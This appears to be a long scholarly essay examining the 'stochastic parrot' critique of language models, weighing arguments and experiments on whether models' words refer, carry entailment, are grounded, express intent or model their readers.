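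The main objection is that a speaker must intend to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because young children refer successfully without thinking about reference. An implicit intention to use a word as one's community uses it would be enough. They leave open whether a language model can have even that intention, which may require consciousness or goals of one's own. Among other externalists, they report, Patrick Butlin accepts that chatbots can refer but not that plain language models can, while Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think models' words refer even though models don't belong to our speech community.

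Mandelkern and Linzen end with the story of Izzy, who spends his life from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that his words refer to things he has never encountered. The story is good evidence that a lack of sensory contact doesn't by itself rule out reference. However, Izzy is human and plainly wants to get out, so it is easy to grant him the intentions that are in doubt for a language model. Mandelkern and Linzen also stipulate that he learns the language from the screen, so the story can't show that anyone could.

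Externalism also makes reference very easy to achieve. An n-gram table that counted the words in Luke's article would output "Peano" too, and the word would have the same history. If that history is sufficient, then the table's words refer, and the fact that a system's words refer is almost no evidence of what it has learned. If history is insufficient because a table can't intend to follow anyone's usage, the argument depends on intention after all. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish Bender and Koller's question, whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, from their own, which is only whether its words stand in that relation. Externalism therefore blocks the step from "the model has seen only form" to "its words refer to nothing", but it doesn't refute the meaning claim. It also counts against the audience claim, because words that refer through their history do so before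 any reader interprets them.

### Fitting two patterns together

Julian Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus*, asks what the octopus would still have to learn if it came ashore. Suppose that from years of listening it has worked out where every color word falls on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms stand for. It then meets A, who shows it examples of light, dark, warm and so on. After these few demonstrations it can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

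Bender conceded something close to this in the online discussion of the paper. She wrote that the patterns in language contain a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle combine the two and get a long way. Michael adds that it shouldn't matter whether the grounding or the text comes first. If hearing "lavender" in conversation teaches a grounded octopus something about the word's meaning, an equally clever octopus should be able to hear the conversation first and get the grounding later. On this account, text supplies most of what a learner needs, and the claim that meaning can't be learned from text alone amounts only to the claim that text can't supply the toehold.

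The toehold might not have to come from anyone's teaching, if the pattern among words fits the pattern among things in only one way. Suppose a learner sorts pictures into three kinds and measures how different the kinds look. Separately, it measures how differently three words behave in text:

| Pictures | Distance | Words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind 1 and kind 2 | 1.0 | "cat" and "dog" | 1.2 |
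| kind 1 and kind 3 | 5.0 | "cat" and "airplane" | 5.1 |
| kind 2 and kind 3 | 6.0 | "dog" and "airplane" | 5.8 |

Let X be the distances between kinds of picture and Y the distances between words. The learner looks for the matching π, an assignment of one word to each kind, that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i<j} \left(X_{ij} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

If kind 1 is "cat", kind 2 "dog" and kind 3 "airplane", the mismatch is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it to 1.49, and the other four matchings all exceed 16. The learner can therefore label the pictures correctly without having seen a caption. This works only because the triangle's three sides have different lengths. If cats and dogs were equally far from airplanes, swapping them would leave the mismatch unchanged, and the learner couldn't tell which label was which. The method also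 can't distinguish Earth from Twin Earth, because the two worlds have exactly the same pattern.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match images to text without paired examples, using 33 vision models and 27 language models. For each category, they averaged a vision model's internal numbers over many images and a language model's over many texts, then searched for the best matching between the two sets of averages. The search is hard because N categories allow N! matchings, and standard commercial software fails on problems with fewer than 30 categories. With a better search method, they found matchings well above chance for many sets of categories, but not all, and accuracy depended heavily on which categories they chose.

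A more recent experiment used individual photographs. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, divided a collection of captioned photographs in two and kept only the images from one half and only the captions from the other. They then looked for a rotation to line up the numbers a vision model used to represent the images with those a text model used to represent the captions. They ran this five times for each of 21 pairs of one vision model and one text model, and it failed in 68 of the 105 runs. When they instead pooled seven vision setups that had processed the same images, and three text models that had processed the same captions, the alignment succeeded in every run. In a test on new images, an average of only about 1% of the captions ranked above the right one. The alignment was much less useful for naming what is in a picture. Its accuracy across ten standard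 image collections was 19.6%, compared with 10.9% without pooling and about 3% for random guessing.

This is close to Bender and Koller's case of text and uncaptioned photographs. The connection between the two can be recovered to some extent, so the case isn't an example of something impossible in principle. But the texts were captions that people had written for similar photographs, which are much easier to match to images than general English is. The system also had images, which a model with only text lacks. Whether such a model still knows part of what "dog" refers to is the same question Michael raises about "lavender".

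### A definition or a prediction?

Michael's essay also explains why evidence of this kind seldom changes anyone's mind. Bender has called it a "category error" to say that a system grasps meaning when it has seen only form. On that reading, the claim that meaning cannot be learned from form is about how the two words are defined, and no performance could count against it. But Koller agreed in the same discussion with an empirical reading, and said that unrestricted communication would "eventually expose" a learner that had only form. Michael points out that this prediction requires only that the system fail some test, so passing any particular test does not refute it.

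Failures also prove less than they seem to. In an experiment by Allyson Ettinger that Michael describes, BERT's first choice to complete "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". This doesn't prove that BERT failed to learn what "not" means, because it was trained to predict what people write, and people don't write down a representative sample of truths. "Black sheep" is a common phrase because most sheep are white, and "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk". A model could encode the relevant facts and still produce a falsehood because falsehoods of that kind are common in text. The same doubt applies to the useless advice about bears that Bender and Koller got from GPT-2.

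Bender commented that whether the octopus could fool A isn't really the point, since the story is meant to show what its input lacks. That position is consistent, but it means the story can't be used as evidence. If the empirical reading is what matters, Christopher Potts and colleagues seem right when they conclude, in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), that it is far from obvious that foundation models could come to understand language, but that nobody has a definitive reason to think they couldn't. Getting further requires saying exactly what a learner would extract from text and what it is allowed to see.

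### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests, which assert what a piece of code should return, give a learner partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could get from such assertions. Their hypothetical learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. Real code offers less, because it contains only the assertions that programmers chose to write. The learner may make finitely many checks on each expression and must then store a representation of it. It succeeds if those representations are enough to determine, in every context and without further checks, whether two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the meaning.

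Their first theorem shows that a learner can find matching representations for equal expressions if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings, starting with the shortest, and asks whether each one equals "2+2". The first yes comes at "4", so the learner stops there and stores that string's position in the list. It stops at the same place for "1+3", so the two representations match. The procedure works for any language of this kind because the search ends, at the latest, when it reaches the expression itself.

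The second theorem concerns languages in which the value of an expression can change with its context. Merrill and his co-authors construct a family of small Python programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to decide when this check has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 10, 500 and 1,000 and gets a yes each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the two expressions have different values at n = 1,001. The learner can ask only finitely many questions, so it will give a wrong answer for some value of M. No learner can therefore emulate every language in the family.

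This result strengthens Bender and Koller's case less than Merrill and colleagues suggest, because the obstacle isn't specific to text. A learner that could run these programs would face it too, since each run also tests only one value of n. The result also depends on requiring perfection over infinitely many contexts. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find where the check stops being true by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of words such as "that" depends on the surroundings.

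The positive theorem also has a limit. The learner can tell that "2+2" and "1+3" are equivalent because they share a position in a list of strings, but nothing connects that position to four coconuts. Together, the theorems narrow the claim that meaning cannot be learned from text. Text that contains assertions can teach a learner which expressions are equivalent, at least in simple languages, and Bender and Koller assume that form doesn't contain this kind of information about standing meaning.

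### Reading entailment off probabilities

Ordinary prose contains few explicit assertions of equality, but people's choices about what to say also carry information. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use those choices to recover entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", for example. They assume that speakers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. A speaker who has said x and believes the world to be in state w says y next with probability

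$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto e^{\alpha I(y \mid x;\, w) - c(y)}$$

where I is the information that y adds for the listener, c is the effort of saying it and α is how much the speaker cares about informing people. If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, and only its cost affects the probability. The same is true when a speaker says y twice in a row. This suggests a test that uses nothing except the probabilities of texts:

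$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x end) is the probability that it consists of x alone.

Suppose that speakers with nothing new to say add a redundant short sentence 5 times for every 100 times they stop. Then "I have two cats. I have a cat." occurs 5 times for every 100 texts that end after "I have two cats", so the left side is 0.05. "I have a cat. I have a cat." is also redundant, so the right side is 0.05 too, and the test correctly indicates entailment. Now let y be "I have a dog". This is new information, so suppose that speakers add it after "I have two cats" 30 times for every 100 times they stop. The left side is then 0.30, but the right side is still 0.05, because repeating "I have a dog" is redundant. The score, which is the logarithm of the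 left side minus the logarithm of the right side, is 0 for the cat and ln 6, or about 1.79, for the dog.

The paper was later corrected because the test can give false positives. A sentence may be rare after x either because it is redundant or because it is almost never true when x is. If very few people with two cats had a dog, the 0.30 in the example would fall and could happen to equal 0.05.

A learner that estimates probabilities by counting would need an impractical amount of text. Each additional word in the sentences multiplies the requirement by about 21. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculate that sentences of four words need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and sentences of ten words need about 10¹⁷. A learner therefore has to generalize from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't. In a toy language with seven possible utterances, even a simple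 n-gram model generalized better than counting whole texts did.

A more general theorem in the same paper drops the assumptions about Grice. It shows that a relation such as entailment can be recovered from an ideal model's probabilities as long as any change in which sentences stand in that relation would change the probability of at least one text. Human language very likely meets this weak condition, though the proof gives no method for recovering the relation. So the claim that form contains no information about standing meaning is false for entailment. The result doesn't extend to reference, since the two pairs of islanders write identical texts with identical entailments. Someone who thinks that meaning consists of inferences will regard the meaning claim as refuted in principle, while someone who thinks it also includes reference will regard it as narrowed.

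*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test with real models, computing the score with GPT-2, the Llama models and several others on thousands of sentence pairs that people had already labeled. The score separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally separated them better. But entailed sentences were supposed to score lower than the rest, and on the general collections they scored higher. The expected direction held only for some special constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

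One reason is that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. The researchers estimate that if speakers avoided redundancy, fewer than one in 20,000 sentences would follow from the ones before it. In samples of real text, the rate ranged from about one in 400 on Wikipedia to one in 50 in news articles. Some of these sentences repeat a point for emphasis. For example, a restaurant reviewer complains about a lemon in a beer and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others sum up or draw a conclusion. The researchers suggest that speakers are more willing to state a conclusion after an explanation because the explanation makes it easier to take in, and that this might reverse the sign. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet explain why some constructions go the other way.

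The trial is decent evidence that the probabilities of real models carry information about entailment. It gives little support to the theory that predicted it, because the researchers had to look at the labels to find out which direction worked. Part of the result could also be due to overlap in topic and vocabulary. A sentence entailed by another usually shares its topic and many of its words, and sentences on the same topic tend to occur together. The researchers compared their score with a baseline that used sentence length, but that comparison doesn't rule out an effect of shared vocabulary.

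## Do today's chatbots mean anything by what they say?

Nearly all of the argument so far concerns a learner that has only text. Today's chatbots also go through post-training and are often trained on pictures, and developers connect them to search engines and other software. These additions may answer some of the six claims in the 2021 passage but not others. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly calls the critique "undead" because some interpretations of it are false and others are still valid.

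### Adding pictures

Bender and Koller always accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs. In 2026 Bender conceded that models trained on images and text together may meet her definition of understanding "in an extremely thin way".

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example of such a model. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for captions. In each round of training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and scores the similarity of every image to every caption. It converts the scores for each image to probabilities, as a language model does with its scores for tokens, and the training program adjusts both networks to make the right caption more probable. After many rounds, the numbers for photographs of dogs are close to the numbers for captions about dogs. Training like this would help the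 octopus distinguish the pair of islanders who use "coconut" for mangos from the other pair, because coconuts and mangos look different in photographs. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* finds that connections between words and their surroundings arise mostly in the middle layers of models.

The link is certainly thin, since it connects "dog" to how dogs look in photographs and to little else. Bender still thinks the parrot description matters. Her position is consistent, because "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) warned about readers who imagine someone behind the text, and showing a model photographs doesn't put anyone there.

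The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière don't think CLIP has even a thin connection to dogs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in final form in February 2026, they distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: links from a word to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding that two speakers share, or to a store of facts. They argue that only links to things in the world are enough, because the other four connect representations to one another without explaining how any of them comes to be about something. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would connect "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would have only recordings to work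 with, just as a language model has only text. The two models would differ in how much they could learn about the world, but neither would be in direct contact with it.

According to the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, a representation needs both information and a history of selection. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, so their firing carries information about edges. Smoke also carries information about fire, but only the neurons can be wrong, because evolution selected them for detecting edges and they fail at that if they fire when no edge is there.

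### Ratings and checked answers

A model trained on text gets its information about the world through the people who wrote the text, much as most people know of enriched uranium only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training can supply the history of selection. Raters rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with it. If an internal state helps the chatbot produce true answers, the training preserves it, and a false answer is then a failure at something the training selected for. Predicting the next token sets no such standard, except perhaps in narrow domains such as board games. On this view, a chatbot trained only on text and ratings can refer to dogs, but CLIP can't, because its training doesn't reward accuracy about the world.

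The contrast with CLIP is hard to accept, because CLIP's success depends on the facts at least as directly as a rater's verdict does. A caption about a jumping dog belongs with a photograph because a dog was jumping in front of the camera. Raters also reward what they believe, so if most of them think the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, training will favor an internal state that tracks popular opinion over one that tracks the truth. Ratings also wouldn't help the octopus work out which pair of islanders it was dealing with. The two pairs' messages match letter for letter, so a sentence that is true in one pair's language is true in the other's, and both pairs would give it the same score.

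Some training rewards don't depend on raters' opinions. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how developers reward a model when a program confirms that its solution to a mathematical or coding problem is correct. This amounts to a very large-scale version of the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding. So for programming languages, the meaning claim doesn't apply to current chatbots. It could still apply to the word "bear", because no program can check most statements about bears.

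When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarized their argument for a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because their claim is modest. They hold that a chatbot's states can be about dogs without the chatbot understanding anything, just as neurons can represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what this kind of grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. This grounding does count against the audience claim, since it would give the text a connection to the world that no reader has to supply, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot tells anyone anything.

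### Tools and written reasoning

Tools let a chatbot look up current information. Suppose a traveler asks whether the 11:15 to Leeds is running, and the chatbot checks a live timetable. Salvaggio thinks this makes the system more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model still receives the train's status as text. That understates the change, because the octopus couldn't look anything up, whereas this chatbot gives a different answer if the train breaks down. A clerk in a windowless office who reads the same timetable also relies on text, and can certainly tell a traveler about the train.

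How much a tool helps ground a model's words may depend on how the model was trained. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They argue that the robot doesn't ground the model's words, because nobody adjusted the model according to whether the apple arrived. They find newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting, because training preserves the internal states that help these models act successfully. By the same reasoning, a coding agent's words would be more likely to be grounded if its developers rewarded it for the results of running its programs.

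With agents, it is also unclear which system the claims are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any content would belong to the language model, to a planning module or to the whole loop of models and tools. Salvaggio's "stochastic flocks" is a response to such systems. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio does not disagree with the parrot metaphor but gives partly rhetorical reasons for avoiding it, including that people often stop listening when they hear it. Salvaggio's one quibble is with the words "without any reference to meaning", which are false on some definitions of meaning in media studies.

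Kempt and Lavie do want to abandon the metaphor, because models now use their own writing to work through problems. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which it can use to find mistakes and try another approach. Theoretical work that Kempt and Lavie cite shows that transformers can solve more kinds of problems this way than by answering immediately. A parrot gains no information from its own utterances. They think the metaphor suited earlier models but now leads people to underestimate chatbots and therefore to be less careful with them.

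This is a good objection to the process claim, if that claim implies that a model can only repeat and recombine. It is weaker against the meaning claim, because an octopus with a notepad would still have only the messages on the cable to learn from. Kempt and Lavie agree that reasoning models lack grounding and common sense. They also cite an experiment in which meaningless filler worked as well as written steps, so the steps a model writes don't always reliably show how it reached its answer. They mainly argue that imitating the steps of reasoning can be a way of reasoning, since it solves problems. That seems right, since a simulated addition gives a real sum. But the argument doesn't extend to meaning something, because an actor who says "I promise" on stage hasn't promised anything.

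### What it takes to tell someone something

Paul Grice gave the standard account of the difference in 1957. For a speaker to mean something by an utterance, the speaker must intend three things:

1. that the hearer come to believe something (or do something);
2. that the hearer recognize this intention;
3. that the hearer come to believe it at least partly because of recognizing the intention.

Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince him even if he had found it lying in the street, so it doesn't matter what the person showing it intends. Only the drawing is a case of meaning in Grice's sense, because it won't convince the man unless he takes the artist to be telling him something.

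Suppose the chatbot tells the traveler, "No, the 11:15 isn't running tonight." A clerk who said this would want her to believe it and to see that he was informing her, and he would expect her to take his word for it. The chatbot at least behaves as if it were trying to get her to believe that the train isn't running. If she replies that she will be on the platform at eleven, it will probably correct her, which a departures board can't do. If she asks whether the sentence was only an example, it will probably explain that it was answering her question, which is some sign that the sentence is meant to be recognized as an answer. But people often make such corrections in the training text, so a model could have learned the pattern without having the purpose. It is most doubtful that the chatbot expects her to take its word, because when it links to the timetable, it is offering evidence she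 can check for herself, which is closer to the photograph.

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects to applying Grice's theory to language models at all. It accepts the view that their outputs are governed by the probability of words and not by truth, and concludes that a theory built on truth is biased from the start. That view of the outputs describes a pretrained model fairly well, but it is less accurate about a chatbot whose developers rewarded it for correct answers.

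### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the intent claim and draw a stronger conclusion from it. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes an object stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she has said something false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a chatbot has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its words mean. When it answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers choose the sensible interpretation themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning, a stronger form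 of the audience claim.

They require only a modest kind of intention. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions or be able to describe what she is doing, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said the sentence. This makes the intent claim partly empirical, because it depends on whether a model contains a state that represents the animal and leads it to write "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that chatbots don't mean anything by what they say. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word refers to the animal or the cricket bat. Similarly, they argue that if a famous boxer dominates the training data for "Muhammad", a chatbot that gives another Muhammad his credit score might refer to the boxer. But the numbers are the same only at the input. After a few layers of attention, the numbers at "bat" differ between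 a conversation about caves and one about cricket. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe models as learning this sort of context-dependent representation.

Another reason given for doubting that chatbots mean anything is that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any intention a model had would be an intention to predict tokens. This argument confuses what a process selects for with what its products aim at. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but Sita isn't trying to reproduce when she mentions the bat.

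Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would answer a request for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers facts about the subway and chooses words to express them. They say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which tokens go together. The evidence on internal world models is directly relevant to whether this is true.

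A better argument is that when a program picks tokens by chance, the same model can give contradictory answers if asked the same question twice. People also vary their wording, but they usually express the same belief each time.

### Whose intention?

The most plausible case for intent rests on the character a chatbot is trained to play, and doesn't require the underlying model to have one fixed set of goals. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that inferring what a text's author believes and wants helps a model predict the next words. A pretrained model can then continue a text in keeping with its supposed author's goals without having goals of its own. Post-training narrows the range of characters, because developers reward one, a helpful assistant, across a huge number of conversations. The resulting chatbot pursues certain aims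 fairly steadily. It asks what an unclear request means and corrects misunderstandings, and there is evidence that models plan some of their wording ahead. If an internal representation of the facts and of the user's question explains the reply about the train, that seems close to the modest kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues take a more skeptical view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A person playing twenty questions who says "I've thought of something" has an object in mind, but a chatbot that says it may not. When someone reruns the chatbot's final answer several times, it can name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. In that case, the chatbot hadn't settled on an object when it said it had thought of one. This is strong evidence about that sentence, but it doesn't easily extend to the reply about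 the train, which depends on the timetable and would be much the same each time. A reasoning model can also write down an object before the game begins.

A chatbot has nothing to lose if the traveler misses her train. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, treats grounding as something that organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them, and so rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution. But a bored clerk who doesn't care whether anyone catches a train still means what he says, so having no stake in this one conversation can't be decisive. Cojocariu could answer that the clerk cares about other things and that a chatbot cares about nothing. That is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has concerns, but it counts against a chatbot meaning anything only if meaning requires concerns, which Grice's three conditions don't mention.

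A court can decide who is accountable for a chatbot's reply without deciding whether anyone meant it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia considered a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had told a man he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. By the accountability test in the parrot paper's footnote, this looks like a case of communicative intent, yet nobody at the airline wanted to tell the man what the chatbot told him. Salvaggio suggests that a model mediates the intent of the company that built it. That may be a fair description of the model's manner and refusals, but it doesn't explain a particular false sentence that the company would have wanted to prevent. People can also mean what they say without being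 accountable for it, as when someone writes a sincere letter anonymously.

### A picture of the reader

Salvaggio is sympathetic to the parrot account but finds its claim that language models have no model of the reader harder to accept than its claims that they have no intent and no model of the world. The reason is that companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader. However, text can suit readers in general without using any information about the person reading it.

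Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs by telling them stories, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't look inside, and the child has to say what Sam thinks the bag contains. Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). To solve a task, a model had to answer every variant of it correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. Older models solved none of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label when the bag was transparent, so at least that model seems to have relied on the familiar form of the story.

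These tests concern characters in stories, but the claim is about readers. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly with MindGames, a persuasion game that Kempt and Lavie cite as evidence of what reasoning models can do. A player has to change someone's choice by revealing the right facts. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people when it was given the other person's preferences at the start, but people did better when players had to find out what the other person knew and wanted. So o1-preview could use information about a listener's mind but was worse than people at seeking it out.

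In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues looked for a model's internal representation of its user. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The probes could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation. The researchers then changed the internal activity to make the model treat the user as, say, more educated, and its answers changed accordingly. This intervention matters more than the probes' accuracy because it shows that the model's answers depended on the representation. Age and education are not states of mind, but they are a fair guide to what someone knows. The 2021 passage's claim that the text is not grounded in *any* model of the reader's mind is now hard to defend for a post-trained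 chatbot.

### Reading minds into text

People have attributed minds to programs that produce text for as long as such programs have existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by following simple rules. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it could turn the sentence into a question about how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

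Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They mention one evolutionary explanation, that it costs an animal little to mistake a windblown bush for a predator and a great deal to mistake a predator for a bush. People do it with far less than language. In a classic experiment, they watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described pursuits, fights and escapes. Knowing how a system works may not prevent the impression, as Weizenbaum's secretary showed. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a study published in 2024, two-thirds thought it at least somewhat possible that ChatGPT had conscious experience, and those who used it more were more inclined to think so. (They asked mainly about consciousness, which is a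 larger thing to attribute than understanding.)

Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, says that the parrot framing was meant to name a mistake in logic: people associate fluent language with intelligence and infer that a fluent model must be intelligent. ELIZA shows that this inference is unreliable. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, just as people who see faces in clouds also see real faces. Freire and colleagues grant that some attributions of mental capacities to machines could be correct. They report a reply from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who point out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but not with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. People's impressions alone seem unlikely to settle this disagreement.

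Code is a better test of the audience claim, because a compiler accepts or rejects a program however anyone interprets it. When one model writes instructions for another, which produces software that passes its tests, there may be no human reader to supply the coherence. The audience claim can't explain why that works. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the instructions mean nothing until a person reads them, but meaning in that sense makes no difference to whether the software runs.

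## What does the account predict, and can it be tested?

In May 2026 Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, so nobody can have "disproved" it or fault it for being "unfalsifiable". Other researchers treat the phrase as a hypothesis and test it with experiments. A result that refutes the hypothesis may not contradict the description, so the two sides often fail to address each other's claims.

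### A description or a hypothesis

On Bender's reading, the phrase only describes how developers build a language model and what its training data lack. This has the advantage that high exam scores don't count against the description, but a chatbot's wrong answers don't support it either. People who cite each new mistake as proof that the models are parrots are treating the phrase as a hypothesis, whether or not Bender does.

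Descriptions, such as "whales are fish", can also be false. The process, world-model and reader-model claims are about what happens inside a machine, and researchers can check them. Bender's position is easier to defend for the intent claim, which depends partly on who is accountable for the text, and for the meaning claim if that claim is a matter of definition.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis most clearly, in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They set aside the term "stochastic parrot" and test a claim that people often take it to imply. This strong parrot hypothesis holds that surface patterns and word co-occurrence explain all of a model's behavior. It is a demanding version of the process claim because a single clear exception refutes it. They looked for one by describing invented languages whose correct sentences go against the patterns of ordinary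 text.

A hypothesis of this kind can be shown to be wrong, so it gains some support when its predictions hold. However, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not claim in 2021 that surface patterns explain all of a model's output, and Bender can fairly reply that refuting the strong hypothesis doesn't refute her. The strong hypothesis is also easy to refute, and someone could give it up and still believe that surface patterns explain nineteen answers out of twenty, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on a chatbot.

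The hypothesis is also vague. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp boundary separates superficial patterns from abstract ones, and that nearly anything a model does is pattern matching if patterns at every level of abstraction count. A defender could then redescribe any success as a subtler pattern. A testable version has to specify in advance which patterns count. One reasonable choice is to include only patterns of token order and proximity that a program could tabulate from the training text.

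### Who defends the account now

Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, which Lupyan criticizes, repeats the claims about meaning and intent, but those claims imply little about how a model arrives at its answers.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) claim more in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They discuss abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely cause, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. They accept that models do nearly as well as people on multiple-choice tests of this skill. But they argue that the models only reproduce the explanatory patterns in human writing, and so have a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". In an example they take from Murray Shanahan, a model asked who first walked on the moon names Neil Armstrong because that is the most common continuation in its training text. They add that this process relies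 only on correlations in the data and uses no external world model.

This is close to the strong hypothesis and includes the world-model claim. Floridi and colleagues limit it to text-only models. They also say that models don't check their explanations against reality unless developers add other systems, "which only proves the point". That is fair about the model alone, since a model that needs help with checking presumably can't do it by itself. But it doesn't predict how a chatbot with a search engine and a code interpreter will perform.

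### Three plus five

Bender and Koller made predictions about behavior in two appendices to the octopus paper. In December 2019 they tested a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. They first gave it A's plea about the bear as a plain question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote the plea into a story in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and collected five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he said that placing the sticks over one's head would stop the heart and remove all fear.

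Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation with no number in it. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. This claim is more definite than most in the debate because it specifies a test and covers a whole class of systems.

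The prediction was wrong, and it was already out of date when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020, because OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of their prompts. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the model got the arithmetic right and, "with some cajoling", produced sensible advice about the bear. The GPT-3 of 2020 had only been pretrained, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition, and human feedback can't explain its success.

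The success is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, though. "Three plus five equals eight" is five words long, so a 5-gram table would complete it correctly if the sentence occurred often enough in the training text, and such a table is a parrot by any standard. Bender and Koller had underestimated what parroting can do. Sums of three-digit numbers are a better test because there are 810,000 ordered pairs, far more than people are likely to have written out as worked examples. GPT-3 could do many of these too, after a few examples in the prompt.

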